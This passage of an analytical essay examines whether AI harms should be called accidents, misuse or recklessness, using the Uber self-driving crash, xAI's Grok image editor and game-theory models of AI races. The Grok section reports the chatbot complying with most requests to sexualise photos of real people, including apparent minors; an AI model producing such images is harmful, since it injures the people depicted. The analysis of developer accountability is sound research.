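Nobody at Uber wanted Herzberg to die, so the crash was an accident in the sense that Byrnes, Bensinger and the engineers use. It is harder to say whether Uber foresaw it. Nobody could have predicted when the crash would happen or who would die, but the company had evidence of each weakness that contributed to her death.

The software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, but Uber trained its operators to watch for people who did. Operators told the NTSB that they had encountered such pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. It rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing cameras, and nobody appears to have reviewed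 any of Vasquez's before the crash.

In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the second person's work simple enough to combine with the driver's, and that the change let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, put two people in each car. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

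The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed a warning to the unit's head, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

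Other evidence looked more reassuring at the time. Uber's records, as the NTSB summarises them, list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. Another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and Uber's car hit something in only two, once a bent bollard and once a parked car. Miller's warning of accidents "nearly every other day" implies a much higher rate, perhaps because it covered minor damage or cars under manual control. An executive who knew only the official list could have thought the programme fairly safe.

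Different people also held different parts of the evidence. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees for a 2018 investigation of the unit, quotes an engineer who said that one team would not know another had disabled a feature. The engineers who limited hard braking in November 2017 relied on an alert operator, only weeks after the company had removed the second operator. Perhaps nobody put these facts together, which would make the engineers less culpable than the commenter assumed. It would not excuse the managers who were responsible for doing so and had no safety plan for it.

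Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, used "accident" as Krueger does. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are "unpredictable and unforeseeable" and this crash was predictable and avoidable. The report itself is labeled "Accident Report" on its cover, which is the engineers' sense of the word. Miller had also used it in that sense, for events that he said happened routinely.

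### Whether the engineers feared looking worse than rivals

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how competition produces danger. They write that the engineers feared an overly sensitive emergency brake would make the car "look bad relative to competitors", but there is little evidence for that particular motive.

The NTSB records technical reasons for both braking decisions. Uber said it had added the one-second wait to stop false alarms from causing needless violent manoeuvres. Uber and Volvo both said that Volvo's system was incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. These obstacles were real, but after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority. It resumed testing nine months after Herzberg's death with Volvo's system switched on. The speed of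 the fix suggests that Uber could have made it earlier, though it does not show why Uber hadn't.

Business Insider's investigation gives a mainly internal motive. The employees alleged that the unit's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the programme, and that they wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

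But the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. They argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. An employee told Business Insider that the gentler settings might also make the ride smoother. The timing is suspicious, and both motives could have played a part.

The record is therefore better evidence of pressure to please the boss than of fear of comparison with other companies' cars. Competition probably had an indirect effect, since Uber was well behind its rivals, which was one reason people doubted the programme's future. The crash is still an imperfect precedent for firm A, because Uber was running a supervised test with a human operator as the main safeguard, and no rival's launch date forced it to put the cars on the road that spring.

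### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture, also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

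Prosecutors charged Vasquez but no Uber engineer or executive. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled a civil claim by Herzberg's husband and daughter.

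Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Federal investigators called the event an accident, yet it ended in a guilty plea to a crime of recklessness. This supports Shah and Byrnes, because the word "accident" did not prevent blame. However, only the last person in the chain faced criminal blame, not the people who had designed the system and removed the second operator. Krueger's fear that developers escape responsibility is reasonable here, though they escaped criminal blame more because of the prosecutors' choices than because of the word.

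The NTSB's recommendations are evidence against Krueger's other worry, that the word "accident" makes people think only of making developers more careful. One of the six recommendations went to Uber. The others went to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of state vehicle officials, and dealt mostly with who should check a company's safety plans before it tests on public roads. Trained investigators can evidently call something an accident and still look well beyond the people closest to it, although none of the six recommendations was aimed at reducing competition between developers.

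### When "accident" is accurate

After a race-driven release, it is accurate to call a harmful event an accident if nobody at the developer wanted it and the system did something its makers did not intend. The release itself is never an accident, because managers chose it. Anyone who uses the word should therefore also say what the developer knew before the release, who approved it, and what pressure they were under. For firm A, a fair sentence would be: "The system accidentally wiped a hospital's records, after A's tests had revealed the fault and A's managers had released the system anyway to keep up with B."

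"Accident" is no longer accurate when the developer was practically certain of the particular harm. If A's tests had shown the damaging action in almost every long session, a customer who lost files in such a session suffered a harm A expected, and "known side effect" would be a better description. When a rare fault affects a product with millions of users, each injury may still be an accident. But if A could predict roughly how many injuries there would be, it accepted that total by launching, and anyone describing the total should say so.

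"Accident" also does not fit a system that caused harm by working as designed, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did. "Incident" is safer in a headline or database entry with no room to explain, because it leaves open whether anyone wanted or foresaw the harm. A regulator could ask about each separately on its reporting form and require dated evidence on whether anyone foresaw the harm.

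## Deciding whether it was misuse

Calling firm A's release "misuse" would blame the people who chose to release the system, which calling it an "accident" often fails to do. Whether the release counts as misuse depends on the definition, and AI researchers wrote the main definitions for different purposes.

### What each definition was for

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use, which is the widest of the definitions. A loose definition was enough for them because they were summarising how others already talked about AI risk. It covers firm A only if selling a system counts as using it, and on that reading nearly every business wrong that involves AI is misuse. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people who worry about misuse want to keep powerful capabilities away from unethical actors, for instance by reviewing research before publication. Such remedies also fit firm A badly,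 because it built the capability itself.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse more narrowly, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and expressly exclude accidents and incompetent use. They wanted to help developers, legislators and platforms decide when to restrict what AI systems can do and who may use them. Because restrictions also hinder honest users, they argue for restrictions only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a well-targeted restriction exists. It makes sense for them to focus on people who want to do harm, since those are the people a filter or an identity check has to stop. A wants no harm, so its release falls outside the definition. But A was not merely incompetent either, and the definition doesn't clearly cover someone who knowingly takes a risk.

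Shah and colleagues define misuse as requiring a user who acts against the developer's intent. They were planning Google DeepMind's defences against such users. The developer runs all of these defences, training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and limiting access to vetted customers. Shah and colleagues therefore had little reason to count the developer as an adversary, but under their definition no developer can commit misuse, even one that attacks a rival with its own system.

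| Definition | A customer attacks a hospital with A's system | Firm A releases the system despite the fault | A developer attacks a rival with its own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical use (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Misuse | Misuse, if releasing counts as using | Misuse |
| Intentional use to achieve harm (Anderljung and Hazell) | Misuse | Not misuse | Misuse |
| User against developer's intent (Shah and colleagues) | Misuse | Not misuse | Not misuse |

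A regulator who copied the last definition into a rule about misuse would have cleared every developer in advance.

### Taking risks with other people's lives

Stretching "misuse" to cover firm A requires showing that the release wronged people whether or not it hurt them. Häggström (2025) offers such an argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver sees a drawbridge starting to open and asks the passengers whether to try jumping it. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

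Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote the paper. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake, and he has asked few or none of those people for permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and humanity survived, but that doesn't justify the decision, just as a safe landing wouldn't justify the driver jumping the bridge without asking.

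Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply to large projects. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse treatment, but if each person affected by a new technology could veto it, technological progress would stop. Häggström therefore looks to democratic consent, which would require an election campaign centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk, and no country has held such an election.

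Some risks are also too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 1 in 10^30, and accepts that the limit on acceptable risk must be somewhere above that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI ends humanity, in exchange for the hope that AI saves us from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure but warns against applying Aaronson's to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or just under half.

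Firm A's system mainly threatens hospital records, not human survival, so the argument applies with less force, but it still applies. If A had published its test results, its customers could have accepted the risk, though the patients of a hospital that bought the system could not. A told neither group. Its managers may answer that B was about to do the same. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of AI companies, but points out that an explanation is not automatically an excuse.

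All this supports calling the release wrong, but gives little support for calling it misuse. Häggström calls the leading companies' conduct "morally impermissible", and we can get from that to "misuse" only by relying on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition. A regulator who saw the word "misuse" would then know that somebody had behaved badly, but no longer whether they were trying to hurt anyone. The regulator needs to know that because a saboteur will look for a way around any safety rule, whereas A might well obey one that also bound B.

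### Harm aimed at and harm foreseen

Philosophers have long distinguished harm that a person aims at from harm that a person merely foresees. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, builds on this distinction. In its common modern form, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is weighty enough to justify the bad. In the standard illustration, one bomber pilot kills civilians as a means of breaking the enemy's morale, while another destroys a weapons factory knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die as a side effect.

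Firm A meets most of these conditions. Selling software is not wrong in itself, and A's managers want to keep their customers, which a wiped database does not help them do. They would be glad if the fault disappeared. This is a moral difference between A and a saboteur, and a good reason to keep the word "misuse" for the saboteur.

A fails the requirement that the good be weighty enough to justify the harm, because an early release mostly benefits A itself. The doctrine does not excuse someone who injures strangers for private advantage.

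Even if the harm was only likely and A's managers sincerely hoped it would not happen, this does not strengthen A's claim that it did not aim at the harm. The doctrine already allows that someone can foresee a harm as certain without aiming at it (what criminal lawyers call oblique intent). Uncertainty matters only when weighing the harm against the benefit of release. Suppose that waiting would cost A $50 million, and that releasing carries a 30% chance of doing $1 billion of harm to others. The expected harm is $300 million, and the release is plainly unjustified. At 3% the expected harm is $30 million, and simply comparing the two amounts favours release. But that comparison treats a dollar for A as making up for a dollar of damage to someone who never agreed to the trade.

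In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added that people who foresee that they will harm others must try to reduce the harm, and must accept some loss to themselves in doing so. A could have released the system to a few hundred customers first, warned them about the fault and refused to sell to hospitals. These steps are easier when the harm is uncertain, because a small release shows how often the fault occurs before many people depend on the system. If A took none of these steps, its regret counts for little.

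Double effect therefore shows that A was not a malicious actor, but not that the release was permissible. "Reckless release" describes what A did better than "misuse".

### Grok's image editor

A different problem arises when users want the harmful result and the developer controls the safeguards. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok, which people could use on Musk's social network, X (PPC Land, 2026). Many posted photographs of real people, mainly women, and told Grok to undress them. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

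The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images". This does not rule out that he knew of sexualised images of children, because an image can be sexualised without nudity.

The users' conduct closely fits the definition of misuse given by Anderljung and Hazell, who in 2023 listed removing clothes from existing pictures among the ways people might misuse image generators. They also described already known safeguards that xAI could have used, such as filtering requests and outputs, or keeping sexual images out of the training data, as OpenAI had done for its image generator DALL-E 2.

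### What xAI knew

The fullest account of what the company knew is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from February 2026. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Two people said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" people since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views.

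Before the December launch, Tangermann reported in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that other former employees had told Business Insider about AI-generated child sexual abuse material on xAI's systems.

It is less clear whether the warnings reached whoever approved the launch. X's safety staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members, while rivals had dozens, and three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Warnings can get lost in a company like that, and if these were, it would suggest negligence by the people who ran it that way. But the image-generator worker was inside xAI and the June post was public, so it is hard to see how managers in charge of image editing could have missed the problem altogether.

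The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X could still cite that rating as evidence that it honestly believed it had the danger under control, but the evidence would be weak because the reports left out the tool that was about to create the problem.

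Within days of the launch, the company must have known about the problem. xAI first restricted image generation and editing to paying users, which, according to Virginia's attorney general, "simply made that generation profitable". X then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes wherever such images were illegal, and said xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. An investigator should therefore judge the launch and the following months separately, because the evidence that the company knew is much stronger for the later period.

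### Whether rivalry was the motive

Former employees told the Post that Musk pressed hard to make Grok more popular and promoted a new metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to it. Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings, which the Post calls a sore spot for Musk. So there is decent evidence that xAI wanted to catch up, though much of it comes from anonymous sources.

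The link between that wish and the missing safeguards is an inference. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the companies removed standard protections to promote a "lagging product", and Vergnolle writes that they removed the guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Neither the lawsuit's reported claims nor the Post's investigation includes a message in which anyone says xAI had to launch the editor in December because of a rival.

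xAI's competitive position also differed from firm A's. Firm A feared that firm B would sell much the same product first. xAI was offering something its rivals wouldn't, because the biggest AI companies had mostly put strict limits on editing pictures of real people. From the start, it had marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected.

This affects how double effect applies. A gains nothing from wiped databases, but sexualised images may have attracted users to Grok, and if xAI was counting on that, the harm was part of its means. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. But publicity from the scandal could explain the rise, and downloads after the launch don't show what xAI planned before it. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk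 of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. This remains a suspicion, but if they proved it, xAI could no longer argue that it never aimed at the harm.

### What courts and regulators have decided

The clearest ruling so far concerns the company's safeguards rather than its state of mind. On 26 March 2026 a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI and Grok to stop generating or distributing images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent. Cyprus Mail (2026) described it as one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such a tool. xAI's lawyers said that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, but, as Tech Policy Press reported, the court was not satisfied that they had made the images impossible. The court also barred X from offering Grok while people could still use it this way, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.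 Each company that disobeys faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The court made the companies responsible for preventing the images even though users had requested them. The order is a preliminary injunction, so a full trial could end differently.

Britain's regulator has moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, lists the inquiry opened in January as still open. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content and has not issued a provisional finding. The inquiry, under British online safety law, covers only X, the platform that carried the images, because Ofcom decided in February that xAI, which built the tool, was outside its jurisdiction, as Digital Policy Alert records.

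The European Commission had not decided its own investigation by 3 December, the week an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia's case rests largely on whether the companies misled people about their safeguards, so the state could win without proving what xAI expected when it launched the editor. A class action filed in California in January addresses xAI's expectations more directly, alleging that the company knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). KQED reports that the arguments in that case have since turned to xAI's terms of service and the plaintiffs' use of pseudonyms.

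### Misuse by users, recklessness by the developer

xAI blames its users. It has said that people who try to create sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". In July it sued a user for the first time, a South Carolina man accused of generating child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By late November it had brought at least three such cases.

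xAI could be right about every one of those users and still have been reckless. Someone who asks Grok to undress a classmate intends the result, and a missing filter is no excuse. The company's responsibility concerns earlier and separate decisions about what Grok would agree to do, who could use it and how long to leave it running. The harm needed both the request and the permissive tool, and blame is not a fixed quantity that shrinks for one party as it grows for the other.

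In American tort law, a third person's deliberate crime sometimes relieves an earlier, careless party of liability. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court-made law, it does not do so when the likelihood of that crime was what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on a tenant's door would struggle to avoid liability for a burglary. If the Post's sources are right, requests to undress people were the danger that xAI had reason to guard against.

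Shah and colleagues' definition works poorly in this case because it counts conduct as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. Virginia says in its lawsuit that for these companies weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If a court agreed that xAI welcomed the images, the users' conduct would not be misuse under this definition, and the classification would depend on what somebody at xAI privately wanted. Anderljung and Hazell's definition avoids this problem because it is based only on the user's aim.

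An incident report on Grok can record separate findings about the users and about xAI, each with its own evidence. Request logs can show that users misused the tool. The finding about xAI depends on the warnings, on who approved the launch and on what the company did once the images had spread. On the public evidence, the December launch was plausibly reckless, and the case for calling xAI's conduct reckless is stronger for the months that followed. Firm A's case needs only a finding about the company, because its system takes damaging actions that no user requested.

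## Testing the structural label: would the harm have come anyway?

Firm A's managers could admit that their release was reckless but argue that it made no difference, because Firm B was about to expose the public to the same danger. If they are right, the release fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of a structural risk, which stays much the same when one actor behaves differently. An investigator can check this with a replacement test, which estimates how much of the harm would still have occurred if A had not released its AI.

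The managers might instead say that anyone else running A would have made the same decision. That could be true even if B had nothing to release, so the investigator can learn little from it about how much harm A's restraint would have prevented.

### The arithmetic of holding back

Suppose each system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster once its maker releases it, and B has a 90% chance of releasing its system whatever A does.

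The two systems could share a flaw, perhaps because the firms trained them in much the same way. If the flaw has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster once either system is on the market, then the total risk is 10% when A releases, and B's release adds nothing. If A holds back, the disaster can happen only if B releases, which has a 90% chance, so the risk is 0.9 × 10% = 9%. Holding back A's system therefore removes one percentage point of risk, and nine-tenths of the risk would have existed anyway.

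The two systems could also have unrelated faults, which would make the dangers independent. If A releases its system, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. B's system has a 9% chance, since there is a 90% chance that B releases it and then a 10% chance that it goes wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.91) = 18.1%. If A holds back, only B's 9% remains, so A's restraint removes about half the risk.

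| Chance that B releases | Shared danger, A releases | Shared danger, A holds back | Independent dangers, A releases | Independent dangers, A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 18.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 1% |

When the dangers are independent, A's restraint lowers the risk by between 9 and 10 percentage points in every row, whatever B plans, because A's system brings a danger of its own. When the danger is shared, A's restraint doesn't reduce the risk if B is certain to release, but halves it if B is 50% likely to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no threshold for how far a risk can fall and still count as roughly the same, but a fall from 10% to 9% is small enough and a fall by half is too large.

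Most real pairs of systems probably share some faults and not others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to deploy too early is more likely when rivals' technologies are more closely correlated. Firms may therefore be most tempted to hurry in markets where a rival's release would do much the same harm. But they also find that firms sometimes delay to learn from a rival's experience, so B might have been waiting for A to go first.

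When harms happen to one customer at a time, it is easier to count the expected number of harms. Suppose A's system would wipe the records of 100 customers in its first year. If A waits, there is a 90% chance that B releases a system with the same fault, and 60% of A's customers would then buy from B. On average, 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 of the losses would still happen, and waiting would prevent the other 46.

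### When A's release changes B's plans

These calculations assume that A's decision doesn't affect B's. Suppose instead that B is 90% likely to release if A does, but only 50% likely if A waits. If the danger is shared, waiting now lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. If the delay also gave B time for tests that halved the danger of its system, the risk would fall to 2.5%. If A released, its managers could truthfully say afterwards that B had been 90% likely to release, but A's own release would have raised that probability from 50%.

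There is some evidence that rivals respond like this. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A's advances could also help B move faster. According to a Lawfare article, competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so a firm that races ahead often speeds up its rivals too.

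A's release could also make the public safer. Suppose A's system carries a 10% risk and B's carries 20%, and A's launch would take enough of the market to cut B's chance of releasing from 90% to 20%. With independent faults, the total risk is 13.6% if A releases and 18% if it waits. Almost any firm in a race would like to believe that its own release makes the public safer, so an investigator should ask for evidence from before the launch.

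"They would have done it anyway" therefore supports the structural label only if B was very likely to release whatever A did, B's system was about as dangerous as A's, and B's release would have caused largely the same harm rather than adding to it. Timing also matters, because if B was a year behind, A's restraint would have given everyone a year to find the fault or prepare for it.

### A race in which every team cuts corners

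In these examples, B's chance of releasing is a guess. Game theorists try to work out such choices from the rivals' incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential attempt, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a second team can replace the first as the source of risk but can't add its own risk to the first team's.

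The number µ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

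Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a win by an equally careful rival. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

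For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 each and a 50% chance of disaster. A rival's success is worth nothing to either team, so a team's expected payoff is its safety level times its chance of winning, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Cutting its safety to 0.4 would raise its chance of winning to 59.5% but lower its payoff to 0.238, while raising its safety to 0.6 would lower its chance of winning to 40.5% and its payoff to 0.243. Each team would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety, but either could then raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by dropping its safety to 0.9.

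Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens if one team refuses to cut corners, but the answer follows from the rules of their model. If A chooses complete safety and B keeps its safety level at 0.5, B wins seven times out of eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. The risk then looks structural. But if B learns of A's choice before making its own, its best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. B then wins two times out of three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. A's payoff also rises, from a quarter to a third. So if A had held back, seven-eighths of the risk would have remained if B had not seen or believed A's restraint, but only about a quarter if it had.

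### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble because they are unlikely to win otherwise. With two teams and e = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability (up to 1), so a team with a capability of 0.2 would accept a 90% chance that its win would cause a disaster.

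If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the risk depends on the gap, Δ, between the two most capable teams. The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to complete safety, without tempting the runner-up to reduce its own safety and overtake. If A leads B by 0.3 and e = 1, A's safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, A could raise its safety level to 0.6.

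The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the middle row, making capabilities public is worse than keeping them private, because the leader takes risks if another strong team is close behind. In the bottom row, where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, making them public is safer.

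Adding teams increases the danger if no team knows any capabilities, including its own, or if every team knows them all. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. For example, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

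Less enmity always reduces the risk. In the two-team example where nobody knows any capabilities, both teams choose complete safety once e falls to 0.5, when losing is half as bad as a disaster. For A's managers, losing customers to B is presumably much less than half as bad as a catastrophe that might kill them. But in the model, the teams suffer all the harm from a disaster. If the system wipes a hospital's records, the patients suffer most, and A's managers may well mind that less than losing to B. That would put their enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues chose not to study.

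### Whether a greater danger stops the race

Later models differ on whether rivals slow down when the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they don't. Each player compares releasing first with letting the rival release first. A catastrophe would harm the player equally in both cases, so that harm cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. Only the prize is left to compare, and Tan assumes it goes almost entirely to the winner. The result is a "suicide region", where rational players release despite expecting a net loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

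Tan assumes that the race has already begun and the rival will continue by default. This is like the top row of the first table, where the danger is shared and the risk is 10% whatever A does. But if B is only 90% likely to release, A's restraint lowers the risk by one percentage point. A then does better to hold back if its loss from the disaster would be more than 100 times its gain from releasing. So if A has even a little doubt that B will release, a large enough danger could deter A.

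In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion to Tan. In their model, two firms adjust their speed continuously and can see each other's progress, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. A disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

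Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. If racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster above 5%, both would do better by slowing down together. But each might still race for fear that the other would.

Knowing about a rival's progress helps these firms sustain restraint, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't respond to one another, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much to gamble. The AI industry seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model in this respect, since companies release systems repeatedly and watch one another.

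Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also leave room for restraint. They model two states deciding whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear losing control of AI enough, and both race if they fear it too little. In one intermediate case, both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A leader could fairly say in this last case that its rival would have gone ahead anyway, but not in the previous one, where its own decision would help determine its rival's.

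Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

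### How much one firm's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to running the replacement test in a model. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 50% of its computing power for this research, the race lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an illustration, not an estimate.

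If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule made all three slow down as much as the first lab, the chance would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. Most of that 27% comes from the lab's own system, since each lab contributes a third of the danger in the model. Even if the other two did not slow down at all, the chance would fall to about 61%.

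So about three-quarters of the risk would have come anyway, and a regulator would achieve far less by restraining one lab than by restraining all three. But the lab's decision still changes the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so its managers can't say it makes no difference.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution. In their model, competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, because a lab that slows down improves the others' odds of winning it. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

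B's position in the race also affects how likely it was to release. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) deals with states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A trailing state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A highly hostile state that is close behind will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and catching up then lowers the shared risk.

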